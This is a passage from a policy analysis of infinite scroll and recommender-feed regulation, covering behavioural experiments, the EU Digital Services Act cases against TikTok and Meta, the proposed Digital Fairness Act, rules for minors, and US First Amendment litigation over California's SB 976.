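*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) reports that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time on YouTube. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a test in which 30 people used the same video site with two kinds of recommendation. The median participant watched for 700 seconds when the software recommended a varied mix and for 1,079 seconds when it recommended videos similar to the last one. People may have liked the similar videos more, or may have found it harder to stop. Similarly, use fell when Meta gave people chronological feeds in 2020, and they may have liked those feeds less or found it easier to stop.

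#### Removing feeds and recommendations

Removing the feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a site. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers removed Facebook's newsfeed for 14 people. Their average visit shortened from 72 seconds to 56, but their total time on Facebook did not fall significantly. One participant still spent a lot of time messaging people there. A second group, who saw reminders of their goals, spent less time on the site each day.

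Lukoff and colleagues built a phone app for watching YouTube and had 46 people use three versions of it for a week each. One opened with recommendations, one opened with a search box, and the third let users switch between the two. People felt more in control and more satisfied when they could switch, and found that their viewing fitted their goals better. The search-first version also increased their sense of control, but they didn't watch less.

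All the participants had said beforehand that they wanted to change how they used YouTube, so they were a receptive group. They weren't unusual, though, since about half of the 606 users in the survey the researchers recruited them from were trying to change their viewing or planned to start within a month. About half of the goals were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies, and only about a third were to watch less. A law that only cut viewing time would therefore leave many of these goals unmet.

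People may also not know what they want instead. Popowski and colleagues found that users describing their ideal feed often left out preferences that mattered to them, such as how much sarcasm they would tolerate in a humorous feed.

#### Adding friction

Another approach is to add friction, a small obstacle that gives people a moment to reconsider. The largest reductions in use came in a trial by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. After two weeks of ordinary use, one group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app and then confirm that they still wanted to use it. Their use fell by 36% and stayed down for the four weeks of the trial. A second group had to state how long they planned to stay, and their use fell by 31%. A third group answered questions about their reasons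 and mood every fifth time they opened an app, and their use hardly changed.

The teenagers who cut their use by a third were as satisfied with social media as before and felt no less connected to other people. This counts against revealed preference, because losing an hour a day of something they valued should have bothered them. But their well-being and sense of control didn't improve either, which counts against the view that they had been scrolling against their will. Perhaps they placed little value on the lost hour, as adults in the American experiment seemed to do with much of their time on social media. The study, with 269 volunteers over four weeks, was too small and short to rule out small changes in either direction.

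The Danish trial made one group of teenagers wait before they reached the feed, rather than while they scrolled. That group opened the apps 59% less often, but their remaining visits were 40% longer. Before the trial, the average TikTok visit lasted less than six minutes, and the typical participant opened Snapchat 25 times a day. Much of the teenagers' use therefore came from frequent short visits, which a page break would do little to prevent.

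*Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) reports a week-long study in which 72 people saw a reminder, modelled on those used by TikTok and Instagram, after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reports that tired people were more likely to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it, which suggests that a gentle prompt may not get them to go to bed.

Meinhardt and colleagues compared three ways of interrupting scrolling among 104 people using TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes, the phone either showed a message suggesting a break, gradually made the video harder to see, or vibrated more and more. The message stopped people soonest and worked best for impulsive people, but those who ignored it quickly came to dislike it. People's opinion of the fading video declined less. Because every participant was interrupted, the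 study shows which interruption worked best but not how much scrolling any of them prevented.

#### Does any experiment isolate infinite scroll?

Two experiments come close to testing whether people scroll by choice. Purpose Mode, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, lets people turn off a set of features on social media sites. The university's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused* lists infinite scroll, autoplay, cluttered pages and saturated colours among the designs that distract people. Meinhardt and colleagues report that users were 21% less distracted with such features off, but that figure is for the whole set, not infinite scroll alone.

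*Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) compared infinite scroll with a feed in which 30 participants had to react to each post before seeing the next. People remembered the posts significantly better when they had to react, which suggests they paid more attention, but most found having to react frustrating. The study did not measure whether people scrolled more than they wanted to, and reacting to every post is far more work than pressing a button after every twenty.

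None of these experiments has measured how much time infinite scroll alone adds, or how much of that time people regret. A platform could find out in a few weeks by showing two large groups the same ranked posts, one with infinite scroll and the other with a "show more" button after every twenty posts. It could then let both groups choose a design for the following month. If most people chose the button, that would be good evidence that infinite scroll keeps them on the platform longer than they want.

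## Off switch, off by default or ban: how much each would achieve

Europe is the best place to compare these rules because the EU is pursuing several at once. It has required an off switch for profiled recommendations since 2023. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces that rule on the largest platforms, took the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta should disable infinite scroll. It then proposed a law that would require only an off switch for infinite scroll. These cases aren't controlled experiments, but together with company documents from American lawsuits, they provide real figures for some of the invented numbers in the harm-removed formula.

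### What the Digital Services Act already requires

The DSA's off switch is in Article 38, which gives people the right to a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several versions to let people switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the feed appears. The platform may still make the profiled feed the default, and it decides what the alternative contains. A company that earns more from the profiled feed has little reason to make the other one good. This fits Szymielewicz's account, in which few people choose the alternatives and many who do soon abandon them.

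Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks, give the Commission much more power. Platforms must assess the risks every year, and their measures against them must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A platform could therefore offer a full set of switches and still break the law if hardly anyone used them and the harm continued.

The DSA doesn't forbid infinite scroll. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text until the Commission proposed two new laws in the autumn of 2026. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that a particular company's design creates a serious risk and that the company has failed to deal with it. This takes years, and the result binds only that company, although rivals with similar feeds can anticipate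 similar action.

### The cases against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. The Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill.

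The Commission wants TikTok to change its app's basic design by adapting the recommender system, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time". "Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase the feature out, or that the feed should stop once someone has scrolled for a while. The second reading would make the demand much milder, since the average TikTok visit in the Danish trial lasted less than six minutes. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them, according to Lexology PRO's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*.

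Documents from American lawsuits give the Commission's criticisms some support. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these documents with the companies' EU risk assessments. TikTok's own studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. According to another internal document, minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time, yet TikTok's EU strategy relies largely on giving users tools to do so.

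TikTok also limited how well those tools could work. Its head of research and development would accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users, and product teams monitored the tools to keep the drop within that limit. At the 90th percentile, users aged 13 to 17 spent about 242 minutes a day in the app. A 5% cut would reduce that by about 12 minutes, to 3 hours and 50 minutes. In the Danish trial, a six-second wait before opening a social media app cut teenagers' use by 36%, about seven times the drop TikTok was prepared to accept.

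These documents should be read with some caution because lawyers suing TikTok chose most of them, some are several years old, and the companies say they haven't had a full chance to present their own evidence. But one would expect a limit of this kind from a company that sells advertising. One employee wrote that the affected users saw ads, so the tools "could also lead to revenue loss". If a law requires an off switch but lets the platform design it, the designers will have the same incentive to protect advertising revenue.

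#### The November findings

The Commission's second set of findings in 2026, issued in July, covered the protection of minors on TikTok. The third, issued on 6 November, concerned TikTok's recommender system. Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of a subject when a user shows interest in it, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

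The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they believe the harm comes from repetition. One video about what someone eats in a day is harmless, but several hundred in a row may not be. Focusing on repetition avoids asking TikTok to delete lawful videos, but someone must still decide which subjects become harmful when repeated.

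TikTok already has several tools that are supposed to break up these sequences. The Commission found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It also judged that TikTok's "dispersion" technique, which is meant to mix other subjects into the feed, was ineffective.

TikTok has poor evidence that its tools work. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company supports its risk rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also doesn't state in its report how much repetition it tolerates.

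TikTok seems to have been able to produce better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else could have shown how much the changes achieved. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but his case points to a risk in the year-long holdouts that Moehring and colleagues propose. Users in those holdouts would miss safety updates along with all the others, so safety updates would need an exception.

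The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would keep the ranked feed but change what it is optimized for, much as Moehring and colleagues suggest. Unlike an off switch, it would also affect people who never open the settings. How much it would help them is uncertain, because users often leave out preferences that matter to them when they describe their ideal feed.

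### The case against Meta

The European Commission announced similar findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four features as the February case against TikTok. The demands are slightly clearer this time. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". Users who want an endless feed could presumably still turn it on.

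Meta replied that the findings ignored what it had already done for teenagers. Its Teen Accounts let parents block Instagram at night and "cap daily screen time at just 15 minutes", according to *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive* (2026), an AP report on BNN Bloomberg. A 15-minute cap would be severe, but it applies only if parents set it. Teen Accounts also do nothing for adults, whom the Commission's findings cover too.

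All these findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it decides they did, it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly seven times the average yearly amount it agreed to pay American states. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026) reports that the investigation began in May 2024 and that a separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram is still open.

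Outsiders have had trouble judging how strong the cases are. In March, Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that the Commission had not yet published the February findings themselves and still had to redact them. The Commission can use a press release to tell a company what to change without showing its reasoning or data. That may be enough to frighten other platforms into acting, but it doesn't help anyone work out how much harm infinite scroll causes.

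### An off switch for endless scrolling

Four months after proposing that Meta turn infinite scroll off by default, the Commission chose a weaker rule for the whole market. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to give consumers accessible and effective controls to disable features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI.

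Article 17 doesn't appear to cover recommender systems. The features Domínguez de Olazábal lists don't include them, and Isola describes the controls in terms of autoplay and infinite scroll. According to Sibony and colleagues, the Commission would have the power to update the article by delegated act, so it might try to add ranked feeds later. For now, Europeans who want to avoid a ranked feed would have to rely on their DSA right to a feed not based on profiling, which applies only on large platforms.

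The Digital Fairness Act improves on the DSA in several ways. It applies to every trader, so a person who moved from Instagram to an endless feed with two million users would find an off switch there too. Any breach of the digital fairness chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a missing switch had harmed anyone. The Commission could also fine companies itself in cases that affect much of the EU.

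Other articles would help keep the switch usable. The act would ban ten deceptive designs, including deliberately complicated ways to refuse something and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that asked users every evening whether to turn endless scrolling back on would probably break the ban on repeated attempts. Article 29 would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the chapter. These rules would make an off switch easier to find and harder for apps to undo, but users would still have to look for it.

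#### Why the Commission rejected off by default

The Commission considered making companies turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

Turning endless scrolling off by default could disrupt business models only if many users left it off, so the Commission's concern about disruption suggests it expects them to. If an off switch is acceptable because it spares the same businesses, that is probably because few people will use it. Someone can reasonably argue that the lost revenue would pay for services people value. But Article 17 is unlikely to greatly reduce compulsive use while hardly affecting the companies that earn money from that use.

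The concern about consumers is more reasonable. If endless feeds were off by default, someone who loves hers would find that it stopped after twenty videos and would have to look for a setting to turn it back on. That is a small inconvenience, and it would happen only once for each app. A person who struggles to stop needs the same few taps to turn an endless feed off, but has to make them while wanting to keep scrolling.

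The Commission used defaults elsewhere in the same act. Article 14 would require providers of games and apps to disable paid virtual currencies by default for minors when they know minors use the product, and turning them on would need a parent's approval. The Commission evidently thinks a default can be proportionate when a child may spend money, but it didn't go as far where the risk was lost sleep.

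Its estimate that the act could prevent €13.7 billion of losses a year covers the whole package, so it can't be used to estimate how much would come from Article 17 or how much more a default would have achieved. In the public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted companies to ask before switching such features on. But these people had chosen to answer a consultation and already favoured a rule, so the wider public could be less enthusiastic.

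#### Cookie banners again?

Domínguez de Olazábal fears that Article 17 will turn out like cookie banners. She argues that companies responded to a valid consent requirement by making the banners hard to get through, and that people's annoyance then became an argument for weakening privacy law. If companies bury the new controls under confusing menus and repeated choices, she warns, users will blame the EU again, and someone will propose weakening the rules in the name of simplification.

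The comparison with cookie banners only partly holds. Banners irritate people because they interrupt everybody, whereas an off switch in a settings menu goes unnoticed. The cookie rule is closer to the off-by default rule that EDRi prefers, because a website needs permission before it sets most tracking cookies. A company that needed permission for endless scrolling would have the same incentive to pester people until they agreed. An off-by-default rule therefore needs strict limits on how often and how insistently a company may ask. The ban on repeated requests would help, but a large green button on the first day might still persuade most people to agree.

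Her other, more worrying warning is that TikTok could cite Article 17, if it becomes law, as proof that an off switch is enough. Peters, writing for the technology industry, already complains that the act overlaps with existing rules. Such an overlap could weaken the Commission's DSA cases, in which it wants more than an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal therefore asks legislators to make clear that an off switch is no defence if the design is otherwise manipulative.

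Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on the act, and they could change Article 17 from an off switch to off by default. Replacing a directive with an EU-wide regulation could leave less room for national laws such as the Dutch bill, which would make the choice between the two matter more.

### Stricter rules for minors

The Commission has gone further for children. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, its guidelines on minors under the DSA recommend turning off autoplay, streaks, push notifications and similar features by default, and prioritizing what children explicitly ask for over how they behave when recommending content. Because these are guidelines, platforms can try to show that they protect children in some other way.

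The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would be binding. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would set 15 as the EU-wide minimum age for opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. The act would also forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this second rule.

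The word "solely" could create a loophole. A platform could add a prediction based on what children say they like to its ranking formula, but give it so little weight that engagement still determined 99% of each score. The feed would then no longer rely "solely" on engagement. A rule that explicit choices must override behaviour would be much stronger. If a 16-year-old taps "not interested" on diet videos, the platform should stop recommending them until she changes her mind, even if she lingers on one later.

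The British government plans to limit infinite scrolling by default for older teenagers. This would go further for them than Article 17, because teenagers who never opened the settings would still get the limit.

#### What Australia's ban shows so far

Early evidence from Australia suggests that a ban on accounts is hard to enforce. Seven in ten under-16s still had accounts months after the ban began. It can have led at most the other three in ten to leave, and some of them probably never had accounts.

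The formula counted a ban as turning the feature off for 100% of users. A ban that only 30% of its targets obey achieves less than an off-by-default setting that 60% of people keep. But Australia's difficulties come largely from having to separate children from adults. If a law stopped a platform from offering endless scrolling to anyone, the company would change its software once, and there would be no adult version for a 14-year-old to get into.

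The British default lies between a ban on accounts and a rule for everyone. Platforms would have to guess users' ages, but a teenager has less reason to lie about her age to get endless scrolling than to keep the account where her friends are. If the limit were only a default, she might also be able to turn it off without lying.

The 70% figure measures evasion, not where the children who did leave went. Some may have gone outside, and others to games, messaging apps or services that the ban doesn't cover. No one has yet measured this substitution in Australia.

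### How many people change a setting

The evidence on uptake is better, though it covers various settings and none of it concerns an off switch for infinite scroll. Chapman and Steinberg found that minors' use of screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls was often below 2%. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional break reminder. Among adults, uptake varies greatly depending on how easy the setting is to find and who the users are.

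| Setting | Users | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Optional break reminder from Meta | Teenagers | About 1% |
| Other optional safety tools on Meta's apps and TikTok | Minors in the US | Often under 2% |
| Filter for keywords and hashtags on TikTok | All users in the EU | Under 6% |
| Chronological feed on X in 2023 | Active adult users in the US | 24% |
| Daily time limits in the 2020 experiment | Adult volunteers in the US | 78% |

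The TikTok figure comes from the company's own risk report, which states that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered keywords or hashtags by March 2025. TikTok is classed as a very large online platform, which requires at least 45 million EU users, so at most 5.8% of its EU users had done this. The figure counts someone who filtered out one word in 2024 the same as someone whose whole feed changed, so it measures adoption and not effect, as Isola complains.

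Layout may explain part of the difference between 2% and 24%. X's users could change feeds with a tap at the top of the main screen, while most safety tools are in the settings. The people also differed, since the X study recruited active users, some of whom followed the news closely and had a reason to prefer the newest posts first. Even so, 24% is far above the 5% assumed earlier for an off switch. This suggests that a law should specify where the switch goes, because a button in the feed could reach several times as many people as one in a menu.

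The 78% figure shows how high uptake can be when researchers offer a tool to volunteers, only 5% of whom were already using an app for the purpose. The low figures therefore don't prove that people are happy with how much they scroll. Many will accept help when it is offered, so a law might work better if it made every user choose once between two equally prominent options. Users would keep control of the decision and wouldn't have to find a hidden setting, but they would be choosing in advance, when they may feel less tempted to scroll than they will later.

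#### How many would keep a default?

No company has published what happens when a large platform turns ranking or infinite scroll off by default, but the X study allows a rough estimate of the possible range. Suppose some X users want the ranked feed enough to turn it on, some want the chronological feed enough to turn it on, and the rest keep whichever feed is the default. When ranking was the default, the 24% who used the chronological feed were the second group, and the other 76% were a mix of the first and third.

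If X had made the chronological feed the default, the third kind of user, who kept the ranked feed only out of inertia, would have joined the 24% already using the chronological one. The total would have been somewhere between 24%, if no one was of this kind, and 100%, if all the ranked feed's users were. The 60% assumed earlier implies that just under half of them were. That seems plausible for X, where many people follow accounts they care about. It may be too high for TikTok, where a user who follows nobody would find a chronological feed empty and quickly turn the recommendations back on.

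Users might keep infinite scroll off for longer than they would keep algorithmic ranking off, if both were off by default. A page that ends after twenty videos still shows the same videos, so users lose only a little convenience and have less reason to look for the setting. But a "show more" button also reminds them that there is a limit they can turn off. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

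### Getting round the rules

Even a ban on infinite scroll can leave the feed almost unchanged. A typical user of the Chinese short-video app described earlier scrolls through about 400 videos in 1.8 hours, or one every 16 seconds. If a law only required the feed to be split into pages, the platform could put 200 videos on each, and a user would scroll for 54 minutes before reaching the end. With 20 videos on a page, the first stop would come after a little over five minutes, about the length of an average TikTok visit in the Danish trial. A ban therefore has to limit page length, or it will have no effect on most visits.

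Platforms could also make up for lost engagement in other ways, such as a notification that brings users back two minutes after the feed stops. The DSA cases are better suited to this problem because the Commission can consider infinite scroll, notifications and recommendations together and judge whether the whole app has become less compulsive. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act should cover designs that undermine the off switch, but if a company obeys Article 17 and then makes its notifications more tempting, that may not count as undermining it.

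Settings that wear off are harder to detect. A user who taps "not interested" and sees fewer diet videos for a week would think the button had worked. When the videos return, she may blame herself for having watched one. The Commission was able to establish that the effect fades because it ran tests over time, with methods it keeps secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. Regulators would need to repeat such tests regularly, since a platform can change how long a setting lasts without changing what users see on the screen.

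### Where the time goes

In the earlier experiments, people spent anywhere from almost none to all of the time they saved on other apps. The closest parallel to a ban on the largest platforms is the test of self-set time limits, in which people spent about half of the time they saved on other apps.

A rule for all services, such as Article 17, should do better, provided people used it on every service. The Danish teenagers had to wait whenever they opened any social media app, so they couldn't avoid the delay by moving from Instagram to TikTok. An off switch lacks this advantage, because a person with five apps has to find the switch in each one. A single phone setting that every app had to follow would solve that problem, much like the browser signals EFF proposes for refusing tracking on every site.

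These figures measure substitution in time, but the formula uses substitution in harm. An hour that moves from TikTok to another endless feed may bring no benefit, but an hour that moves to a podcast or a film might bring a lot. If half of the time saved goes to substitutes, they therefore probably bring back less than half of the harm, unless the new app is worse.

### Which numbers in the formula are real

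Some data now exist for two of the formula's four terms, the share of users with the feature off and substitution. Nobody has measured the share of harm that occurs on covered platforms, but this would not matter under a law covering every service, because the share would be 100%. The share of harm that the feature causes remains a guess. The Commission's investigation of TikTok may show how often the feed repeats distressing videos, but not how much the repetition adds to users' distress.

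The table below repeats the earlier calculation with the measured uptake figures and with 50% substitution, the share of time that moved to other apps in the 2020 experiment. It keeps the invented figures of 90% for coverage and 40% for the feature's share of the harm.

| Rule for large platforms | Users with the feature off | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100% | 18% |
| Off by default | 24% to 100% | 4% to 18% |
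| Off switch at the top of the feed | 24% | 4% |
| Off switch in the settings | 2% | 0.4% |

The absolute numbers in the last column are still unreliable because they depend on the invented 40%. If the feature causes only 10% of the harm, they all fall to a quarter of their value. But the ratios between the rules stay the same, because the unknown share multiplies each row equally. A switch that 24% of people use removes twelve times as much of the harm as one that 2% use, assuming that both groups suffer about equally from the feature and are equally likely to move to another app.

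Turning the feature off by default has the widest range in the table. At the low end it achieves no more than a well-placed off switch, and at the high end it achieves as much as a ban while still letting people turn the feature back on. Knowing how many people do so would narrow the range, and platforms could record this from the first day of any such rule. If Britain's limit on scrolling for older teenagers goes ahead, the government could require platforms to publish the figure.

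## Free speech and the limits of the law

A law that requires an off switch, sets a default or bans a feature must still survive challenges in court. In the United States, much depends on whether ranking posts is expression, like editing a newspaper, or a product feature. The First Amendment limits how a state can regulate expression, but a state can regulate a product feature much as it requires seat belts in cars. Platforms argue that they are editors, states argue that the platforms make a product, and some judges have agreed with each side.

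The answer decides how much a state has to prove.

| If the court finds that the law | The state must show | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't restrict expression | A rational reason for the law | The state |
| Restricts expression, whatever its subject | A substantial aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law not much broader than the aim requires (intermediate scrutiny) | Depends on the case |
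| Restricts expression because of its subject or message | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it (strict scrutiny) | The company |

A law against recommending diet videos to teenagers would face strict scrutiny, because it singles out a subject. A law against using people's viewing history to choose any videos would probably face intermediate scrutiny if choosing videos counts as expression, and hardly any scrutiny if it doesn't.

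### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared feeds with older collections of other people's speech. Under earlier rulings, Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticized, and Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. But California could make a shopping mall let people hand out leaflets, because the owner wasn't expressing anything by running a mall.

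Kagan likened Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage to newspapers and parades. Both companies enforce lengthy written rules about what they don't want to promote. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021. A platform that uses such rules to choose and order posts is making expressive choices, even if it allows nearly everything else. But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't worked out what else the laws covered.

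In a footnote to the ruling, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why such feeds might be different. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write software to do it, the software carries out their choice. It is less clear that anybody has chosen to express anything when the software just shows each person whatever it predicts they will like.

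Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives on social media. The US Supreme Court held that a government may not override a private speaker's choices to get a better balance of views, and that this aim fails even intermediate scrutiny.

Political harm to people who don't use the apps is one of the best reasons for overruling users who like their feeds, but it is also one of the hardest to use in an American court. A state could cite the experiment in which switching on X's ranking moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but a ban defended on that ground would look like an attempt to change the mix of opinions people see. Reducing hostility is a more neutral aim, though hostility is also something posts express. Protecting health or sleep is legally safer.

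### California's law and the first appeal

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing an "addictive feed" to a user they know is under 18. The law defines this as a feed that uses information about the user or the user's device to select or order other users' posts. It exempts private messages and posts from accounts the user has asked to follow. Parents can also limit how long their child uses a personalized feed each day, and the default limit is one hour. The law does not restrict infinite scroll, so a 15-year-old can keep scrolling through posts from followed accounts until they run out.

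The trade association NetChoice sued on behalf of the industry and mostly lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a spectrum of algorithms. One that promotes the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". A court has to know how a feed works to place it on that spectrum, so each company would have to bring its own case. NetChoice also couldn't get the feed rules struck down for everyone, because it hadn't shown how they would affect the rest of the internet, and Nelson raised ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb as examples.

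NetChoice complained in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the judges had offered no workable test of when a feed is expressive. The complaint is fair, because a spectrum with two clear ends doesn't help much with Instagram, which is somewhere in the middle.

The court also ruled on two smaller design rules in SB 976. One made minors' accounts private by default, so that only people connected to them could see their posts. Nelson upheld this rule under intermediate scrutiny because it applies to every post regardless of subject and "logically serves" the aim of protecting minors' mental health by reducing screen time. The other hid the number of likes on a post by default. It failed strict scrutiny because a like count is a statement that the state was forbidding platforms to make, and California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

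Earlier in the case, the trial judge had blocked two other parts of the law, which limited notifications to minors at certain hours and required companies to report how many minors used their services. California didn't appeal. Courts can therefore block mild rules too. The loss of the reporting requirement matters especially to people who would rely on disclosure, since platforms may resist publishing figures as well as changing their feeds.

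None of these rulings settles whether a state could ban infinite scroll. A required page break would resemble the private-account rule because it would apply to every post and aim to reduce use. It would also let the platform keep choosing and ordering posts, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on ranking. But a judge blocked the limit on notifications even though it also applied to every subject.

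### The feed as a mirror

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Each company said its feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies don't decide what "this" is. Their software selects it by predicting what will keep a particular user engaged, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". When a platform removes hate speech, it applies a rule that people wrote because they think hate speech is bad. Showing someone cat videos involves no such judgment about cats. Davila called this judgment a "moral valence" and held that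 personalization lacks it. Since SB 976 lets platforms moderate as before, he saw no expression for it to restrict.

Feeds reflect what companies choose to reward as well as what users like. The same person sees different feeds on different platforms, and a platform can reorder a feed by changing the weights in its scoring formula, even if nothing about the user has changed. These formulas still partly support the comparison of a feed to a mirror, because a prediction that someone will comment can work the same way for a post about cats as for one about cancer.

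It is harder to say whether those choices are expressive. An engineer who gives replies a high weight is judging which reactions are worth having, and may have no opinion about the posts that provoke them. Davila wasn't persuaded that feeds are expressive just because people set the software's goals, since a decision to maximize engagement is not in itself a message. He also called feeds "passive receptacles" and "dumb pipes" for other people's speech, phrases from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, which the majority didn't join. They poorly describe a system that picks a few dozen posts out of thousands.

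The companies also argued that the law restricts what minors can read and watch. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything on the platform. They can search for a video they have heard of, but recommendations are useful because they show people things they wouldn't have thought to look for.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila wrote that more facts could change the outcome. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that on 21 August he refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would do them irreparable harm. In September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, and in October California asked the court to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The appeal is pending. From January 2027, platforms will also have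 to assess whether users are minors.

### Masnick's objection

In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that the ruling protects a platform when it deletes a post but not when it recommends one. He finds this backwards, because recommending restricts speech less than deleting does. In his view, predicting what a reader will like is also an opinion, and editors have always tried to give readers what they want. Publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction choose what will excite their customers, and nobody thinks they need a moral purpose to claim First Amendment protection.

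Davila cites a Supreme Court decision that the Constitution protects moral judgments about art and literature, but as Techdirt points out, it doesn't follow that other judgments are unprotected. The parade case also counts against Davila, since the parade's organizers let in almost anybody and had no single message. Techdirt's comparison with tabloids is less convincing, because a tabloid editor has read the story and decided to print it, while nobody at TikTok has watched most of the videos in a given user's feed.

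Demotion is a bigger problem for the ruling. People write the policies on what to demote, such as YouTube's policy on "borderline" videos, and these policies plainly express a view, but the ranking software applies them. Davila noted that recommender systems sometimes promote self-harm content that the platforms' own rules condemn, and took this as evidence that moderation and personalization are separate. Techdirt concludes that they are not separate, because a platform would fix the failure by changing how the recommender ranks such posts.

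This shows that moderation and personalization overlap. But SB 976 restricts the use of information about the user, so a platform may still demote borderline videos for everyone. Masnick's objection is therefore stronger against Davila's reasoning than against the law.

Masnick also warns that if recommendations aren't speech, the government could dictate both recommendations and search results. SB 976 exempts some searches, but the reasoning wouldn't require later laws to do the same. A ban on search engines using personal data could well survive under Davila's approach. But *Moody* gives companies strong grounds to resist an order to recommend patriotic videos, because such an order would select posts for what they say. Laws that look neutral but happen to hurt one side pose a greater danger.

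### Is the whole feed speech, or only part of it?

Robert Hinkle, the federal judge hearing the Florida case that the Supreme Court sent back, has read *Moody* differently. Masnick and Gellis quote his June 2026 ruling in *facial challenge*, a page of Techdirt posts. Florida argued that algorithms arrange feeds mainly by users' viewing habits. Hinkle replied that people write the standards that influence the result, and that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation." He didn't decide the whole case, which is going to trial.

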